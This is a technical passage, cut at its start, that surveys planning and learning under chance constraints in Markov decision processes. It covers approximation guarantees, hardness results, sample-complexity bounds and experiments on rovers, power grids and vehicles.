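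$$10^7\times100^6\times2\times10^6=2\times10^{25}$$

operations. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations per second would take nearly eight months. Without a constraint, backward induction on the same process needs about 200,000 multiplications.

The formula overstates the work when failure means reaching an unsafe state, because it allows for budgets as large as the total cost of a run. A risk budget is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so about $1/\ell$ values are enough. Counting table entries directly over this smaller range gives about $2\times10^{20}$ operations. If each action has at most four next states, rounding errors come from only four additions, so the planner can use a coarser grid. The count then falls to about $10^{15}$, which takes a little over a day at ten billion operations per second.

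With a cost limit, $S$ must include the accumulated cost. McMahan puts the number of augmented states on the order of $SH^2(c_{\max}-c_{\min})/\varepsilon$, which turns the rover's 100 states into a million. Substituting this into the formula gives $2\times10^{49}$ operations. Halving $\varepsilon$ now multiplies the work by 512, because $\varepsilon$ affects both the budgets and the number of states. Actions with only four next states would again reduce the work, but the direct count would still be about $10^{19}$.

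These are worst-case counts. McMahan also tested the algorithm on ordinary knapsack problems written as decision processes with a single possible next state. It ran faster than the textbook knapsack FPTAS and almost always stayed within the weight limit, although the guarantee allows it to go over.

### When a small excess is too large

Whether an excess of $\varepsilon$ is acceptable depends mainly on its size relative to Δ. With Δ = 0.2 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a policy may fail with probability 0.21, which few planners would mind if their estimates of the transition probabilities are no more accurate than ±0.01. With Δ = 0.001, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a failure probability of 0.011, eleven times the bound. Reducing the excess to a tenth of that bound requires $\varepsilon=0.0001$, which multiplies the running time given by the formula by a million, even without a cost limit.

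McMahan states a separate result for relative errors, but the grid width printed there does not work for small bounds. It divides by the limit $B$:

$$\ell=\frac{\varepsilon}{B\,(H(S+1)+1)}.$$

For the rover, a bound of 0.001 and a relative error of 10% would give a grid width of about 0.1, a hundred times the bound. Multiplying by $B$ instead would give a width of about $10^{-7}$ and the intended guarantee. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* multiplies by the limit in its own relative scheme. With this correction, the number of grid points grows in proportion to 1/Δ, so the running time is polynomial only if Δ is not exponentially small.

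A planner who must respect Δ can run the algorithm with the bound Δ − $\varepsilon$. The failure probability may exceed this tighter bound by up to $\varepsilon$, so it is at most Δ. This only works if $\varepsilon$ is no larger than Δ, which rules out Δ = 0.001 with $\varepsilon=0.01$. The reward guarantee also becomes weaker, because the policy only has to match the best reward under the tighter bound.

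For deterministic policies, that reward can be much lower. In the left–right example, the best deterministic policy earns 5 with Δ = 0.1 and nothing with any smaller bound. In the three-state example, the optimum falls from 73.3 to 60 as soon as Δ drops below 1/6. Randomised policies lose reward only gradually as Δ decreases.

With a cost limit, the planner must also tighten $d$, which can remove every feasible policy even if randomisation is allowed. If the only road to the airport takes exactly 60 minutes, tightening the limit from 60 minutes to 59.99 makes the problem infeasible. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for limits that must always hold, the optimal value changes continuously with the rewards but can jump when the costs or the limit change slightly. Rounding rewards is therefore much safer than rounding costs.

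The paper also measured the loss from tightening on random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 items. It compared the rewards from its approximation algorithm under the original limit, which can only overestimate the achievable reward, and under a tightened limit, which guarantees feasibility. The two rewards were close even in the worst of the ten trials for each size. With 100 items and a permitted relative excess of 10%, the algorithm took two seconds, while the exact method needed about a minute for 15 items. But these problems had a single state and weights drawn uniformly at random, so many sets of items had similar values, and a slightly tighter limit rarely ruled out every good set.

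Before tightening anything, a planner can check whether the returned policy's failure probability is already within Δ. When failure means entering an unsafe state, one backward pass computes this probability exactly.

### Rounding only the cost

With one chance constraint on cost, a planner can keep the failure probability exact and relax only the cost limit. The argument combines methods from earlier sections. Round every cost down to a multiple of $\varepsilon/h$, where $h$ is the horizon, and let $C$ and $\hat C$ be the true and rounded totals. Then

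$$\hat C\le C\le\hat C+\varepsilon .$$

Any policy that satisfies the original constraint also satisfies it with the rounded costs, so the best policy for the rounded problem earns at least the true optimum. If its true cost exceeds $d+\varepsilon$, its rounded cost exceeds $d$, so

$$\Pr(C>d+\varepsilon)\le\Pr(\hat C>d)\le\Delta .$$

When randomisation is allowed, the linear program over states and rounded totals finds this policy. If costs lie between 0 and $c_{\max}$, there are about $h^2c_{\max}/\varepsilon$ rounded totals. Rounding the driver's 30 link times down to whole seconds gives a total error of less than half a minute. The resulting policy earns at least the optimum for the original time limit, and the trip takes more than 60.5 minutes with probability at most 5%. The rounding adds no error to this probability.

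For deterministic policies, the planner can apply the FPTAS with reward targets to the same augmented states. The resulting policy loses a small fraction of the reward and exceeds the cost limit by at most $\varepsilon$, but again keeps the failure probability at or below Δ. McMahan's algorithm is more useful when there are several constraints, or when the planner requires the full reward from a deterministic policy.

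The table compares the guarantees. The rows for rounded totals combine existing methods in the way just described.

| Method | Failure | Policy | Reward | Failure probability | Cost limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of plans, rounded rewards | Unsafe state | Deterministic, with memory | At least $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum | At most Δ | Not applicable | Constant horizon |
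| One row per state, rounded rewards | Unsafe state | Deterministic, Markov | Within $\varepsilon U_{\max}$ of the optimum | At most Δ | Not applicable | Small, separate clusters |
| Remembered reward targets | Unsafe state | Deterministic, with memory | At least $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum | At most Δ | Not applicable | Non-negative rewards |
| Rounded risk budgets | Either kind | Deterministic, with memory | At least the optimum | At most Δ + $\varepsilon$ | Relaxed by $\varepsilon$ for cost overruns | Moderate costs, fixed number of constraints |
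| Rounded totals and linear program | Cost overrun | Randomised, with memory | At least the optimum | At most Δ | Relaxed by $\varepsilon$ | Moderate costs |
| Rounded totals and reward targets | Cost overrun | Deterministic, with memory | At least $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimum | At most Δ | Relaxed by $\varepsilon$ | Moderate costs, non-negative rewards, one constraint |

### How far the guarantees could improve

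The moderate-costs condition requires the largest cost to be at most polynomial in the size of the input. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm needs some such condition. In a knapsack problem with whole-number weights, multiplying all the weights and the limit by 1,000 makes the smallest possible overrun 1,000. An algorithm that guarantees the full reward with an excess of at most 1 could then not exceed the limit at all, so it would solve the original problem exactly.

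Measuring the excess relative to the limit removes this obstacle when costs are non-negative. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that the problem remains NP-hard if costs can be negative. For example, if a run starts with a cost of $1-W$ and its limit is 1, it can include exactly the sets of items that weigh at most $W$. Allowing a relative excess of 10% raises the limit only to 1.1, which admits no further set.

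These proofs also apply to chance constraints on deterministic policies, because nothing in these processes is random, so allowing a failure probability below 1 makes no difference. Rewards need a similar condition, because it is impossible to guarantee losing at most a fixed amount when rewards can be arbitrarily large. Scaling up the values of a knapsack problem would again make that amount negligible.

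McMahan describes his guarantees as the best possible, citing these results and the hardness of problems with many constraints. Those findings show that a planner cannot simply drop the conditions on costs and on the number of constraints. But they don't show that a single chance constraint requires exceeding both the cost and probability limits, and rounding only the cost avoids exceeding the probability limit. They also don't show that the large exponents in the running time are necessary. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* reports that rounding differences instead of sums already gives a quadratic speed-up, and leaves open whether an asymptotically faster FPTAS exists.

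## Learning a policy when the transition probabilities are unknown

So far the planner has known the transition probabilities. A planner who has to estimate them from data needs enough samples as well as enough computing time, but a problem that takes a long time to compute may not need many samples.

The knapsack chain, whose items come one after another without any randomness, shows that finding the best policy can be hard even when learning the process takes few samples. With 50 items, a learner who knows that nothing is random can learn the whole process from 100 samples, by trying each combination of state and action once. Choosing the best items is still NP-hard. Kane and Lovett (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar gap for very large processes whose optimal values are a linear function of known features. A polynomial number of samples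 is enough, but no randomised polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP, which is about as unlikely as P = NP.

### A table of violation probabilities

In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (September 2026), Chenbei Lu and Hongyu Yi study how to learn a policy under chance constraints when the transition probabilities are unknown. Their learner takes the rewards and costs as given and has access to a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The learner draws $n$ samples for each of the $|S||A|$ state–action pairs.

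Costs are discounted, and Lu and Yi cut off the run after $H$ steps and round the costs as described earlier. Let $\theta$ be the remaining cost allowance in grid units and $w_k(s,a)$ the rounded charge for action $a$ at step $k$. For a deterministic policy that uses the state, the allowance and the time, let $q_k(s,\theta)$ be the probability that the allowance runs out by step $H$. It is 1 at step $H$ if $\theta<0$ and 0 otherwise. Before that,

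$$q_k(s,\theta)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_{k+1}\big(s',\theta-w_k(s,a)\big),\qquad a=\pi_k(s,\theta).$$

This is the recursion for the execution risk, applied to augmented states. Replacing $P$ with the observed frequencies $\hat P$ would be dangerous because a learner that searches for high rewards within the bound tends to pick policies whose risk it has underestimated.

Lu and Yi therefore compute a pessimistic table, the Bellman distributional certificate. Each step uses the worst transition probabilities that are still plausible given the data:

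$$\bar q_k(s,\theta)=\max_{p\in C(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\bar q_{k+1}\big(s',\theta-w_k(s,a)\big).$$

The confidence set $C(s,a)$ contains every distribution $p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\ln\frac{\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s')}\le\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{(m-1)\ln(n+1)+\ln(|S||A|/\zeta)}{n}.$$

The sum on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from the observed frequencies. Here $m$ is the largest number of possible next states for any action, and $\zeta$ is the permitted probability that at least one set does not contain the true distribution.

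Suppose there are ten states and two actions, with $m=2$ and $\zeta=5\%$. If an action failed in 20 of 1,000 samples, the certificate uses a failure probability of 5.1% instead of the observed 2%. If it failed in 2,000 of 100,000 samples, the certificate uses 2.3%. If it never failed in 1,000 samples, the certificate still uses 1.3%, because the failure might be too rare to have appeared.

### Why one set of samples covers every policy

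If every confidence set contains the true distribution, the certificate is never below the true failure probability, whichever policy the learner evaluates. The proof is by induction backward from step $H$, where the true and pessimistic tables agree. If the pessimistic entries are at least as large as the true ones at step $k+1$, averaging them with the true probabilities gives at least the true value at step $k$. The maximum over the confidence set is at least as large as this average, because the set contains the true probabilities.

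The guarantee depends on chance only through whether the example's 20 confidence sets all contain the true transition probabilities. If they do, the learner can inspect the data, compare any number of policies and certify the best one with the same samples.

Testing the policies separately would require many more samples. With $\gamma=0.9$, 47 steps and 492 allowance values, as in the earlier example, ten states give a table of 231,240 entries and up to $2^{231{,}240}$ deterministic policies. The number of samples needed to guarantee all the estimates at once grows with the natural logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 160,000 here, compared with about 3 for the logarithm of 20.

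The certificate is useful only if its pessimism doesn't build up too quickly from step to step, and Lu and Yi prove this by comparing whole runs. The divergences of the individual steps add up to at most $H\kappa$, and by Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with divergence $D$ give any event probabilities that differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. The estimated model's probabilities are therefore within $\sqrt{H\kappa/2}$ of both the true model's and the pessimistic model's, so the certificate overstates the risk by at most $2\sqrt{H\kappa/2}$. This bound grows only with the square root of the run length $H$.

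### What each term of the sample bound pays for

The learner maximises estimated reward among policies whose certificate is at most $\Delta-\tfrac34\rho$, where $\rho$ is a safety margin. If no policy passes, it returns "unresolved". Lu and Yi prove that

$$\tilde O\Big(|S||A|\Big[\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\Big]\Big)$$

samples are enough, where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, the resulting policy satisfies the original chance constraint exactly. Its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy whose failure probability, under the rounded costs, is at most $\Delta-\rho$.

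The first term comes from estimating the reward and the second from certifying safety. Both contain one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective length of the run. The reward term has two more such factors because the discounted reward can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which magnifies any error, while a probability never exceeds 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\rho=0.01$, each term is 100,000 per state–action pair, before constants and logarithms. Reducing $\rho$ to 0.001 raises the second term to ten million.

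The safety certificate is valid for any sample size $n$, so too few samples reduce the reward but do not weaken the safety guarantee. A learner with little data returns an overcautious policy or none at all.

Lu and Yi also prove a matching lower bound. For the safety term, they construct a process in which each state has one safe action, and the learner has to find it in nearly every state. With an effective run length of $T=1/(1-\gamma)$, the safe action fails with probability of order $1/T$ at each step and the others fail slightly more often, by an amount of order $\rho/T$. Telling two such probabilities apart takes about

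$$\frac{1/T}{(\rho/T)^2}=\frac{T}{\rho^2}$$

samples, since the variance of a single sample is about $1/T$. All rewards are zero, so this is the price of finding any safe policy. For the reward term, the lower bound uses a process in which every policy is safe. The learner therefore pays the same for reward as it would without a constraint, even though planning has become NP-hard.

### Margins, next states and the missing planner

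Comparable bounds for limits on expected cost look worse. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves upper and lower bounds of order

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\sigma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

for learning a policy that satisfies the limit exactly, where $\sigma$ is the amount by which the safest policy stays below it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains the corresponding bound for a finite horizon, without a generative model. Here the two accuracies multiply, whereas Lu and Yi only add them.

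A chance constraint is not easier to learn, though, because the two guarantees compare the learner with different policies. The expected-cost learner has to match the best policy that meets the original limit, while Lu and Yi's learner only has to match the best policy that meets the limit with a margin. That policy can be far worse when policies are deterministic. In the left–right example with Δ = 0.1, it earns nothing instead of 5, so a learner that earns nothing meets the guarantee for any positive $\rho$. Lu and Yi note that rounding the costs can have a similar effect.

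The second assumption is that each action has at most $m$ possible next states, where $m$ is known and does not grow with the size of the process. This holds for a rover that can only reach neighbouring squares. The full sample bound is proportional to $m$, so if an action could lead to any state, the bound would grow with $|S|^2$.

The third assumption is an oracle, a hypothetical procedure that finds the best certified policy in a class fixed before sampling. Lu and Yi state that this assumption does not make the NP-hard planning problem solvable in polynomial time. The number of allowance values does not appear in the sample bound, but the planner's running time may grow with it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends treating sample bounds as information-theoretic targets and checking separately whether the computation is feasible.

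### The result it improves on

The closest earlier method is that of Yi and colleagues, who estimate the transition probabilities and then simulate every deterministic policy in the estimated model. Apart from logarithms, their bound for identifying all the feasible policies is

$$\frac{f_{\max}^2\,|S|^2|A|}{g_{\min}^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

Here $f_{\max}$ is the highest probability density of the total cost under any policy, and $g_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between any policy's failure probability and Δ. If even one policy has a failure probability of exactly Δ, then $g_{\min} = 0$ and the bound is infinite. This happens in the three-state example with Δ = 1/6, where the best policy fails with probability exactly 1/6. With a margin, a learner can ignore that policy and settle for the one that earns 60 instead of 73.3.

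Lu and Yi restate the earlier bound in their own terms as $|S|^2|A|(1-\gamma)^{-4}(\varepsilon^{-2}+\rho^{-2})$. For 176 states and $\gamma=0.85$, the new bound is smaller by a factor of about 1,200 in the reward term and 52,000 in the safety term, if constants are ignored. In both terms, a factor of 176, the number of states, comes from the assumption that there are few possible next states. The rest comes from a weaker dependence on the length of the run.

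### Two experiments with short lists of policies

The first experiment uses a synthetic process with eight decision states. In each state, a safe action gives a reward of 0.45 and fails with probability 0.002, while a risky action gives a reward of 0.72 to 0.87 and fails with probability 0.014 to 0.040. The discount factor is 0.95 and Δ = 0.13. Lu and Yi repeated the experiment 150 times for each sample size.

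With 1,000 samples per state–action pair, the learner never returned a policy. With 2,000 it returned one in 30 trials, and with 5,000 or more it returned one in every trial. Every policy it returned was feasible. With eight million samples, the average reward was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best feasible policy. A learner that used Markov's inequality to replace the chance constraint with a limit on expected cost averaged 3.908, about 11% less.

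In the second experiment, the policy controls a battery in the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test model of a power grid. The state records the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand. The probability that the total discounted overload on the power lines exceeds 0.30 must be at most 0.15.

| Samples per state–action pair | Trials that returned a policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | 0 of 60 | unresolved |
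| 1,500 | 59 of 60 | a cautious policy, reward 4.452 |
| 4,000 | 60 of 60 | the best policy in 52 trials |
| 5,000 | 60 of 60 | the best policy in every trial, reward 4.464 |

The expected-cost method needed 20,000 samples to return anything. Even with the true probabilities, it would earn 4.455, so using the chance constraint instead earns only 0.2% more here.

The learner needed far less data than the proof requires. The proof's condition, $\sqrt{H\kappa/2}\le\rho/8$, means about ten billion samples per state–action pair with the settings of the battery experiment. The upper and lower bounds match in how the number of samples grows, but they are of little use for estimating how much data a particular problem needs.

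Neither experiment tests the hard part of planning. Lu and Yi search 256 policies in the first and 145 in the second, so they can try every policy instead of using the oracle. None of these policies chooses actions based on the remaining cost allowance.

For randomised policies, Lu and Yi adjust the action probabilities gradually and then test the result on new runs, because this method has no certificate that covers all policies. In the synthetic process, the method trained on 168 million runs and selected a policy that earned 4.295, compared with 4.510 for the best randomised policy that Lu and Yi found by numerical search. The selected policy failed in 12.6% of 602,267 test runs, which was low enough to pass with an allowance for error. The guarantee covers the safety of an accepted policy but not how close its reward is to the best possible, because the method may stop at a local optimum.

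### Marking the first violation

Lu and Yi can ignore costs that come late enough because they discount future costs. There is no such cut-off when failure means entering an unsafe state at any time over an infinite horizon, because late failures count as much as early ones.

Cordiano and colleagues, writing in August 2026, therefore add to the state a variable that marks the first violation, which is the drop in the failure flag $b_k$ described earlier:

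$$\psi_k=b_{k-1}-b_k .$$

The expected value of $\psi_k$ is the probability that the first violation happens at step $k$, so for a safe starting state the chance constraint becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\psi_k\Big]\le\Delta .$$

From this form, we can see when a solution can exist. If a run that has stayed safe so far always has at least a 0.1% chance of failing at the next step, it eventually fails with probability 1. The risk must therefore shrink over time, for example with first-violation probabilities of 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, which add up to 10%. Cordiano and colleagues show that this is possible even with unbounded random disturbances, if their effect shrinks fast enough as the system settles.

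To solve the problem, they charge a price $\lambda$ for the first violation and adjust it repeatedly. If $p_j$ is the failure probability of a policy that is optimal at price $\lambda_j$, the next price is

$$\lambda_{j+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_j+\alpha_j(p_j-\Delta)\},$$

with step sizes $\alpha_j$ that slowly shrink. They claim that this leads to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible, even when the planner could randomise.

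The proof has a gap, because it assumes that the failure probabilities $p_j$ converge. In the example of the rover at the cliff, they don't. The edge track earns 9.8 with a 2% risk and the inland track earns 4 safely, so the rover takes the edge when $\lambda$ is below 290 and goes inland when it is above. With a risk bound of Δ = 1%, $\lambda$ rises each time the rover chooses the edge and falls each time it chooses the inland track. $\lambda$ approaches 290, but the risk keeps switching between 2% and 0. The optimal policy flips a coin to choose the track, and no deterministic policy within the bound can earn as much. The same problem occurs with discounting, though the numbers differ.

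Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that deterministic policies are enough when every individual state has probability zero. Their result does not close the gap, because Cordiano and colleagues fix the starting state. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) uses a lottery over policies for a related infinite-horizon problem, reaching a target while limiting the probability of entering states to avoid. It also gives an example in which policies that ignore the time step succeed with probability almost 1 lower than the best Markov policy.

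### What the neural networks learn

The learning-based method of Cordiano and colleagues assumes that the dynamics are known and can be sampled. It learns the value function with neural networks because a table cannot cover continuous states. One network estimates the cost after a failure, when safety no longer matters, and another estimates the cost before a failure for a range of penalties for failure.

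They tested the method on a vehicle that was allowed to hit a rectangular obstacle with probability at most 10%. From one starting point, the learned controller hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 simulated runs, at an average cost of 528. A controller that replanned six steps ahead hit it in 17% of runs, at an average cost of 672. The learned controller took 0.01 seconds per decision, and the replanning controller took 2.94 seconds. But the replanning controller used only 25 random scenarios and was limited to ten seconds per decision, so it might have done well with more scenarios and time.

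The learned policy failed in at most 10% of runs at 168 of 185 starting points. It failed in 10% to 20% of runs at eleven others, and in 20% to 71% at the remaining six. Each failure rate comes from 500 runs, so chance could explain a rate slightly above 10%, but not one of 71%. Cordiano and colleagues give no bound on the networks' error and leave one to future work. For finite horizons, *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* does bound the loss of safety from replacing a continuous state with a grid.

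### When no number of samples is enough

When the transition probabilities are unknown, it can be impossible to learn a policy that satisfies an infinite-horizon constraint, even where planning is trivial. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives an example with two actions. One moves to a safe final state and the other to an unsafe final state, each with probability $p$. Otherwise the state does not change, and the learner does not know which action is which.

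The right action is obvious when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown and $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 samples show no move 99% of the time, and the learner can only guess. Repeating the wrong action forever leads to certain failure. No fixed number of samples guarantees the right choice for every $p$, because $p$ could always be smaller. Over 100 steps, the wrong action would fail with a probability of only 0.01%, so the mistake would hardly matter.

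Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that, even with a generative model and unlimited computing time, the same problem affects every objective in their logical language that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) obtains a polynomial sample bound by including the time that finite runs need to match the long-run behaviour. In the example, that time is proportional to $1/p$, so the guarantee is useful only if the decisive events are not too rare.
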